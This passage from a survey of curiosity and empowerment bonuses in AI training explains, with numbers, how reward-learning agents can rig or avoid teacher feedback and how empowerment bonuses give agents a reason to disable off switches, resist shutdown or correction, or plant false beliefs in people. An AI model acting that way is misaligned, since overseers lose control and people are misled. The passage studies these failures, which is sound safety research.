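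Researchers have tested information gain with people, but for choosing questions rather than actions. Users in the study by Bıyık and colleagues found information-gain questions easier than volume-removal questions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, and the robot learned faster from the information-gain questions. Volume removal is a weak baseline, however, and nobody seems to have tested with people whether a learner with a bonus like RUNE's gets stuck on contested behaviour, or whether a better measure would get it unstuck.

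### Influencing the answers

An agent may also gain by changing what the teacher says. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Such an agent does best if it ends up with a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor gives 1 under the doctor's. The mother would recommend banker and the father doctor. A child who knows this and maximises the final reward asks the mother. Now suppose asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available through the father, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions.

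Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. Formally, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), giving the probability of each reward function R in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions can then reveal which world it is in but can't change which reward function is correct in that world. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

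A weaker condition, *unriggable*, requires only that the agent can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. It doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

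An agent may also avoid asking. In a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent collect either money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent could first ask a parent which career to pursue. It knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning process gave each career a probability of one half until it asked. Going straight for the money therefore had an expected reward of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope had an expected reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent took the money and so scored −0.1 under the doctor reward function.

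A curiosity bonus could correct this only if it were very large. The agent would have to receive more than 4.2 for settling the career question. A bonus for information about the world would be zero, since the agent already knew what the parents would say. Curiosity also wouldn't correct the choice of parent when they disagree. Either answer settles the question, so both earn the same bonus, and the agent still prefers the mother.

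Armstrong and colleagues propose making the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whichever one she would have named. The agent could no longer gain by avoiding her or asking someone else. When both parents favoured "doctor", it went straight to the stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

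Current preference learners have a simpler protection, because they don't plan for changes in their own reward. RUNE recalculates all stored rewards whenever its reward models change, and UBP2 keeps its models fixed while it plans. Neither is directly rewarded for influencing people's future answers, though either could still learn behaviour that happens to mislead the people judging it. The argument applies more directly to an agent that plans across many rounds of questions and can predict how people will respond.

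The counterfactual repair also has a drawback, because the designer has to define in advance the default policy, what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so letting people correct a mistaken reward later also gives such an agent something to manipulate.

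## Empowerment of the agent and empowerment of the person

The child who chose which parent to ask used influence only to get a larger reward, whereas an agent with an empowerment bonus earns reward for the influence itself.

In a deterministic world, where every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A room from which it can reach eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, and a dead end with two outcomes has 1 bit. Suppose the taught reward is 1 per step in the dead end and 0 in the room, and the agent also receives a bonus of β times its empowerment. A step in the dead end then gives 1 + β and a step in the room gives 3β, so the room is better once β exceeds 0.5. Because the bonus doesn't fade with practice, the agent then stays in the room forever.

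The room attracts the agent less when its controls are unreliable. If the eight outcomes form a ring and each choice leads equally often to the intended outcome or to the next one along, the room's empowerment is only 2 bits, and the agent neglects the task only when β exceeds 1.

The effect of the bonus also depends on its horizon. Suppose the eight outcomes are staying in the room and entering any of seven dead ends, and that an agent in a dead end can either stay or go back. Wherever it starts, the agent can end up in any of the eight places after two steps. A bonus with a two-step horizon is therefore 3 bits everywhere, and the agent goes to the taught reward whatever β is. This is true only because the agent can leave the dead ends. A dead end with no way out has low empowerment at any horizon.

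### One objective for reward and control

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, look for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ α × taught reward + β × log ( p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) ) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, and p(a | s, s′) is the probability an observer would assign to that action after seeing the states before and after it. If the agent chooses evenly among four actions with four different results, π is 1/4 and p is 1, so the logarithm is 2 bits. If all four actions have the same result, the observer can't tell which one the agent chose, so p is also 1/4 and the bonus is zero.

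The formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when α = 1 and β = 0, and when α = 0 and β = 1 the agent maximises only its influence, summed over time.

Between these extremes, the agent has to vary its own behaviour to earn the bonus, because an observer who already knows which action the agent will take learns nothing from its result. Suppose two actions lead to different but equally good states, and only one of the actions gives a taught reward of 1. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α × reward / β). With α = β = 1, it takes the worse action 27% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 steps.

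Leibfried and colleagues also propose a version without this side effect. The agent first learns a separate policy for empowerment alone, and the designer then adds each state's empowerment to the taught reward as a fixed bonus. The agent no longer has to act unpredictably, but it is still drawn to states with many outcomes, as it was to the room.

In a grid world with the goal in the lower left, pure empowerment gave the highest values to the open area in the upper right and low values to corners and dead ends. As α rose and β fell, the high values moved to the goal. In tests on simulated robots, with ten runs per method, both versions initially learned faster than ordinary algorithms on three pendulum tasks. One of them also sped up early learning on a four-legged robot, and the other helped on a hopper and a humanoid. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, the strongest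 ordinary algorithm in the comparison. Leibfried and colleagues were not surprised, since a task may give its highest rewards in states with little empowerment. They suggest changing the balance between the two rewards during training.

### A reason to resist correction

An agent that people have switched off has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays on forever in the room where its empowerment is 3 bits earns 300β in total bonuses. A correction that removes four of the eight outcomes lowers its empowerment by 1 bit per step and its total bonuses by 100β. An agent rewarded for its own control therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off or corrected in this way, just as it has a reason to avoid a task in a dead end.

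Several things have to be true before it acts on that reason:

- Its model of the world has to predict that the correction will reduce its options. Teaching it a new skill would increase them.
- It has to be able to affect what happens, and to care about events that far ahead. A shutdown 1,000 steps away lowers the present value of its bonuses by only about 0.013β.
- The bonus has to outweigh whatever taught reward the agent would lose by resisting.
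- Training has to find the resisting behaviour, which it may fail to do even when that behaviour earns the most.

The better-known argument about power and shutdown holds that even agents with no drive for control will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that being useful for a goal is not enough to make an agent seek power. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes but would not rob a bank, because of other values such as fairness and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

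An empowerment bonus closes part of this gap, since it rewards the agent for control itself. The agent's other rewards can still outweigh the bonus, so the result depends on the size of β. Thorstad adds that wanting some power is far from wanting enough to disempower humanity. The logarithm partly supports this, because going from 8 outcomes to 16 earns the same extra bit as going from one million to two million. But the bonus has no upper limit, so more control always increases it.

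*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related way that an agent can come to resist shutdown. If a person wants the agent to shut down, and the agent earns some reward for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking such steps.

One proposed remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot that is certain of its reward has an incentive to do so unless the person is perfectly rational. If the robot is instead unsure what the person wants, it can have a reason to leave the switch working, because a decision to press it is evidence of the person's preferences.

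A built-in drive weakens this remedy. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a person. The person knows which it is and will switch the robot off if it is −10. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 on average, and disabling it is worth 0. If the robot also earns a total bonus *b* for staying on, leaving the switch alone is worth 5 + *b*/2 and disabling it is worth *b*, so the robot disables the switch once *b* exceeds 10. In the room with 3 bits, a β of just over 0.033 is enough. The robot can learn about the taught reward from the person's decision, but not about the bonus, which it already computes itself.

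Experiments support only the first part of this argument. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, modelled on Minecraft, with empowerment as its only motivation. The agent rearranged the blocks and dealt with hazards to survive, and then to reach more of the world. As the formula predicts, it protected itself without any reward for survival itself. But nobody tried to correct the agent or switch it off, and there seems to be no published test of whether an agent rewarded for its own empowerment disables an off switch or resists retraining.

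### Rewarding the person's control

Empowerment can also be measured for a person. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* uses it to define a robot's self-preservation, its protection of a human partner and its response to that partner's actions, and gives a small demonstration of each. Later work mainly keeps the part about the human. An assistant that increases what a person can do might help without working out what the person wants.

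Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), give the assistant the reward

general reward + c × the person's empowerment

where the general reward covers things like avoiding collisions and *c* is a weight. They illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot wrongly infers B and opens only that. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

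They compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the person's goal. The alternative method, *goal inference*, keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

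| Assistant's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when its list of possible goals was short and included the true one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. The assistant that used empowerment avoided this problem but took longer because it also cleared paths the person didn't need.

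Computing empowerment takes too long for a live experiment, so Du and colleagues used a substitute that simulates ten random action sequences from the current state and measures how widely their end points vary. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. They landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included the substitute and in 17% when it didn't. The copilot had learned to steady the craft. Players found that it made parts of the task easier, though some noticed they had less control over the side thrusters.

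The weight *c* was 0.001. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented any landing. A craft in the air can still go to many places, but the player wanted to land in a particular one. This conflict is much like the one between the room and the dead end, except that the agent is now keeping someone else's options open.

### Counting the control a person uses

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace empowerment with *effective empowerment*, which leaves out the maximum over possible ways of acting. The assistant maximises

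Σ γᵗ I(the person's action now; a later state)

where the later state is a random number of steps ahead. Someone who could press any of eight buttons with eight different results has an empowerment of 3 bits, but if they always press the same one, their effective empowerment is zero.

To estimate it, the method trains networks to summarise which states are likely to follow from the present one. These summaries are called *successor features*. One network takes the person's action into account and another does not. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions for the state that follows. If a state has a probability of 0.5 given the person's action and 0.25 when the action is unknown, the reward is 1 bit.

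Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and the person's own reward. When the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (k / e) × the person's average reward

where *k* describes how reliably the person chooses better actions and *e* is about 2.718. Raising the person's effective empowerment thus raises the minimum reward the person can expect, though quadrupling the former only doubles the latter.

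The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so its guarantee holds on average over those goals, and a person with one particular goal may do worse. The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. This excludes permanent losses, such as a serious injury, where a guarantee would matter most.

On the task with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The table shows scores from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate human players.

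| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. No real people took part, and the method requires observing the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

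### Language models that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete code. Such assistants often write a long passage based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains them to write the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer.

It starts from finished programs and cuts each one at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the method keeps the longest stretch for which

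−log₂ (probability of the stretch) < η

The assistant learns to produce that stretch and then stop. Suppose the next five pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first four together have a probability of 0.83, and adding the fifth lowers it to 0.33. With η = 0.32, the lower limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to stop after the fourth piece.

The reasoning is that a person who writes predictable text exercises little control, because the information that the next piece of text gives about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about the piece itself. However, this is only an upper limit. A variable name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, and the method would still leave the choice to the programmer.

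The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by the same language model that later played the programmer in the main tests. On 554 new problems, the trained assistants led to correct programs more often than any alternative. For one of the three assistant models, the success rate was more than double that of the best alternative.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

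| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The study had no second assistant that was equally brief, so some of the preference may be for shorter and rarer suggestions, however they are chosen. The threshold was also looser here. At η = 4, the assistant trains on any stretch with a probability above 6%, which can include real decisions. Ellis and colleagues point out that training the assistant to empower itself by the same principle would produce a general power-seeking agent.

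### When more options are not what a person wants

Myers and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that hinders people from having children. Many worthwhile things require giving up other options, and an assistant that knows nothing of a person's goals can't tell such a commitment from a loss.

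Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, answer part of this with a different measure. For each possible goal *g*, they take the probability C that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

with ζ above 1, and preferably 2, so that reliable options count for more. Two certain outcomes are worth 1 bit. Four outcomes that each work half the time are worth log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as having a single certain outcome.

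The measure also allows for people's mistakes, so offering more choices can reduce it. Suppose a person is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option they intend as any other single option. Without discounting, the measure is 0.63 bits for a menu of two, 1.09 bits for six and only 0.65 bits for 20, so a robot maximising it would offer about six options. Because people make mistakes, the robot would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command. In one example, with mistakes in 10% of steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to ask once and then obey.

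None of this solves the problem for the family, whose loss of options is real and deliberate. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant gives more weight to goals it has reason to think the person holds. That would help, but the assistant would again have to infer the person's goals, which these methods were meant to avoid. Du and colleagues also recommend combining empowerment with goal inference, since each tends to fail where the other works.

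### What the assistant believes about people

Every one of these measures needs a model of how the person behaves. The copilot's substitute uses simulated random actions, Empower relies on a language model's predictions, and Heitzig and Potham assume the robot already has a correct model of how people would pursue each goal. If the model overestimates a person's skill, the assistant may count options the person can't use. If it treats current habits as fixed, the assistant gives no value to options the person has never tried.

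An assistant that can influence people may also find changing them easier than helping them. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped people coordinate. They propose a penalty for the gap between how people expect others to behave and how the robot expects those others to behave. Their robot also favours actions that score better but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure is wrong. They warn that training could still produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. Their paper contains proofs and hypotheses but no experiments.

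Their analysis also shows that rewarding the person's power doesn't guarantee that the person can switch the robot off. In a simple model, the person can do more with the robot's help than without it, and the robot controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. For most settings, the robot keeps the pause button working unless pauses are too likely or its help is too valuable, but it disables the destroy button because destruction would take its help away permanently rather than for a while. The robot protects itself because it is one of the person's assets in its model, not because it has a drive to survive. A robot that overrated its own usefulness would therefore protect itself for no good reason.

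### People the assistant is not helping

An assistant may also increase one person's options at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured

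the bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

and counted the layouts in which this was positive. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
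| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

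The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them to stop it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements. Rewarding empowerment was thus the safer objective for bystanders when the assistant was most capable, though it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts. These figures count how often bystanders lost influence but not how much influence they lost, and the simulated people never adapted to the assistant.

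An obvious remedy is to reward the sum of the two people's empowerment. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned considerably less reward. A sum is also indifferent to who holds the power. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power I as

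P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. With ξ = 1, the two rules rank the same situations differently:

| Power of two people, in bits | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.44 |

Unlike the sum, which favours the most unequal case, P favours the equal one. It can protect individuals very strongly. At ξ = 3, if eight people have 1 bit each, no gain for seven of them can make up for reducing the eighth to zero. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme and defend it as a minimal right of each individual. This protection applies only to people the robot's model includes, so someone still has to decide who counts as a bystander.

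## Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

Language models also learn from human teaching, and researchers have begun adding curiosity bonuses to that training. When a model writes, its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. The taught reward usually comes at the end of the answer, either from a reward model or, in tasks such as mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer.

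Many designers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting version, the *reference model*. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, the penalised reward is

reward − λ log ( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

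π_ref(y) × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.05, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Even with the penalty, a small difference in score can make the policy rarely give an answer that is nearly as good.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this narrowing in Gemma-2B, a small open model. The model wrote ten summaries of each text, and the researchers calculated what share of the word sequences in each set were distinct. That share fell from 40% before reinforcement learning to 21% after it.

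Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, found a similar loss when a model learned to write database queries, which a program can check. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

On a test set unlike the training data, GRPO raised the share of questions the model got right with its most probable answer from 69.0% to 74.7%. But the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%, as the model lost some correct answers that it used to give occasionally.

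A bonus for unusual answers has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues' bonus recovered only a small part of the loss, bringing the two figures to 78.0% and 85.6%.

### What counts as new in a text

Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so a useful curiosity bonus has to measure how similar they are, and a crude measure can fail. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried compressing each mathematical answer into a short code and counting how often each code came up. Most answers received the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts could not be used to distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

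Sun and colleagues' method, CD-RLHF, adapts the intrinsic curiosity module. The bonus is a small network's error in predicting how the next token will change the representation of the text. A token gets no bonus if it was the model's most probable choice, so about 20% of tokens are eligible.

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, unlike switching channels on a noisy TV, so the network's error reflects only what it has not learned or cannot represent. The bonus falls as the network trains.

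CD-RLHF made answers more varied than ordinary training did in all eight cases, which covered four models on two tasks, summarising and following instructions. For Gemma-2B's summaries, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 21% to 28%, still well below the original 40%. The reward model's scores dropped only slightly, by 0.03 at most, and some rose.

The method in *Count Counts*, called MERCI, estimates how often similar text has come up. At every position in an answer, it labels the text so far with 20 fresh coin flips, scored as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the labels. The best prediction for a text is the average of all the labels it has received. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After *n* visits the flips partly cancel, and the average square is about

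1 / n

The network gives similar predictions for similar texts, so it can estimate a count for a text it was not trained on. MERCI averages these values over the answer and takes the square root.

MERCI then filters the bonus, keeping only the highest values within each answer and discarding those on isolated tokens. In mathematics, it also excludes program code, which is irrelevant there. Zhang and colleagues say the filter is meant to prevent a model from earning the bonus through repetition or rare characters.

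MERCI raised average accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 11.2% with GRPO alone to 13.4%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%. On three of the five other problem sets, the share solved at least once fell by less than one percentage point.

*RepExp*, from Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, uses the language model's own internal representations without training another network. It averages them over the answer to get a list of numbers, *h*, and computes the bonus

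hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = cI + the sum of hhᵀ over all answers in the group

Here *c* is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same representation and the eighth answer's representation points in an unrelated direction. If *c* is very small, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets about 1.

RepExp's bonus resembles a count, but covers only the current group of answers. It is calculated afresh for each training batch, so a type of answer that is in the minority every time keeps earning a high bonus, however often the model has given it before. RepExp therefore rewards variety even when there is nothing left to learn.

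On the 2024 AIME, a model trained with RepExp solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO alone solved in 256. On other mathematics problems, its answers were less likely under the original model, while the GRPO model's were more likely. This suggests that RepExp did more than make the original model's most likely answers more frequent.

Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure to select varied answers from a pool without further training. Stronger models benefited more, while some weak ones did worse than with random selection, perhaps because their representations were less informative. Selection also didn't help when the answers came from high-temperature sampling, which makes a model's choices more random. They suspect that incoherent answers look new without being more likely to be correct. This resembles the noisy TV problem, except that the model produces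 the noise.

Dai and colleagues' method, CDE, uses two other signals. One is how improbable the model's answer was under its own policy. The other is disagreement among several estimates of an unfinished answer's value, each trained on a different sample of experience. With 16 estimates, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The disagreement fell during training, as it should if it measures unfamiliarity.

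### A bonus with a cap

For this second signal, Dai and colleagues take the average of −log p over all the tokens in an answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. Call this average B. With the settings they used, the total reward is

r + β × min( |r| / 3, B )

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The cap keeps the bonus from exceeding a third of the original reward when β = 1. The table shows four answers at that weight, assuming that every token in an answer has the same probability.

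| Answer | Probability of each token | B | Capped bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Any correct answer still earns more than any wrong one. Without the cap, a wrong answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.1 would earn −1 + 2.30 = 1.30, more than the familiar correct answer.

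The formula also penalises wrong answers more when the model is confident in them. In ordinary GRPO training, the model at first gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference persisted, so the model's confidence remained a useful sign of whether its answer was right.

Average accuracy on the four tests rose from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6%. This gain depended on reducing β during training. A constant β gave 48.2%, the same as no bonus. The best schedule kept β high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

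GRPO weakens the cap because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, four of them familiar and four unusual, with the total rewards in the table. The familiar answers get an advantage of −1 and the unusual ones get +1. Correct answers also get +1 when they make up half of a group without a bonus, so training would reinforce the unusual mistakes just as strongly.

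MERCI avoids this by adding its bonus after the division and limiting it to a fraction of the existing advantage. When every answer in a group gets the same grade, that advantage is zero, and so is the bonus. MERCI therefore doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails.

### When the penalty cancels the bonus

CD-RLHF adds its bonus to the reward that trains the policy. Another group of methods instead adds a bonus to the training of the reward model, which is then trained both to fit people's comparisons and to make the best achievable penalised reward as high as possible. This is meant to produce optimistic reward estimates for answers that people haven't judged, so that the policy will try them.

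Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the usual penalty this bonus doesn't change the optimal policy. Because comparisons don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, the reward model can satisfy the bonus by adding the same amount to every score, which raises every policy's reward equally.

Some designers measure the distance from the reference model in other ways, and there the bonus can do the opposite of what they intend. With one common alternative, the *forward KL divergence*, it becomes the average of

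log ( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

over answers drawn from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. A policy that does exactly the same gets a bonus of 0, while one that gives each answer half the time gets −0.37. The highest possible bonus goes to a policy that hasn't moved at all. This happens because the reward that the bonus tries to raise already includes the penalty, which is smallest for familiar answers.

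Li and colleagues tested the bonus exactly as formulated, on two models. With the usual penalty, the bonus made no difference to the results. With two other penalties, it lowered the win rate against the starting model in three of four cases. Earlier methods of this kind did improve their models, and Li and colleagues attribute this to approximations that changed the bonus in practice.

Their replacement, the *general exploratory bonus*, directly rewards the policy for giving lower probabilities to answers the reference model produces. They apply it only to answers that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't suppress good ones. With the usual penalty, three versions of the bonus raised one model's win rate from 78.4% to 79.7–81.0%, and the other's from 73.1% to 74.3–75.0%.

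The bonus barely changed variety. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% without it and between 26.9% and 27.4% with it. The bonus helped more on mathematics problems when Li and colleagues trained only on those the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. The share of test problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%.

### Counting judgements instead of answers

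An answer can be rare under the reference model even though people have already judged many like it. *DEPO*, from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore measures novelty against past comparisons. For each pair of answers, it takes the difference ψ between their internal representations and computes

b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

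γ is a scaling factor, and V is a matrix that records the differences in all the pairs judged so far. Under simple assumptions, if *n* earlier pairs differed in exactly the same way, *b* is proportional to 1/√(1 + n). This is almost the same as the count bonus from the beginning, except that it counts judgements instead of visits. It also resembles the bonus for reward uncertainty that RUNE gives robot arms.

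DEPO builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats u = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the answer's reward, and DEPO adds a bonus of

1 / (1 + exp(−(u + b)))

Making the answer more probable increases this bonus, but only slightly when earlier training has made *u* very low. At *u* = −3, the slope of the bonus is 0.045 when *b* = 0 and 0.105 when *b* = 1. DEPO can therefore keep a model from ceasing to produce a kind of answer on the basis of very few comparisons.

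In the experiments, however, *b* was typically only about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most 2%. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain much of DEPO's advantage.

That advantage was also small. After three rounds of training, DEPO's win rate against the starting model was 74.1% on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 73.2% for POPO, a similar method that doesn't use *b*. Doubling the weight of the whole bonus lowered DEPO's win rate to 72.4%.

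Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell in the second round and partly recovered in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration can do harm in the short term, but the drop is poor evidence that the exploration bonus did any harm. DPO, which has no such bonus, fell the most, from 32.8% to 30.8%, while DEPO fell from 32.8% to 32.2%.

### Curiosity about the user

A conversation also lets a model learn about the particular person it is talking to. A reward model trained on many people's judgements tends to favour answers that suit the average user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, give each simulated user a hidden type, such as a learning style or a combination of age, personality and injuries. The taught reward comes only at the end of the conversation, but after every turn the model also receives

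γφ(b′) − φ(b)

where *b* and *b′* are its beliefs about the user's type before and after the user's reply, and φ measures how accurate those beliefs are.

Suppose φ is the probability the model assigns to the user's true type, and γ = 1. A model acting as a fitness adviser starts with a 25% belief that a user has an injured knee, and the user does have one. If the model asks about injuries and the reply raises this belief to 90%, it earns a bonus of 0.65. If it offers a standard exercise plan and the user just says thanks, the belief stays at 25% and the model earns no bonus.

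With only the final reward, the model has to discover by trial and error that a question near the start led to better advice at the end. The curiosity bonus rewards the question as soon as the user's reply is informative, even if the advice that follows is still poor. The model can then learn to adapt to users who are rare in the training data, whom a single policy for everyone would mostly ignore.

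The bonus is a form of potential-based shaping, so in theory it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wan and colleagues also examined rewarding how accurate the belief is on every turn, instead of how much it improves. An adviser that is 90% sure would then earn 0.9 for each further turn, which could lead it to prolong the conversation.

In simulated conversations about teaching and exercise, models trained with the method learned more about users and adapted to them better than models trained with the final reward alone. Other language models played the users, and these simulated users might reveal their type more readily than people do.

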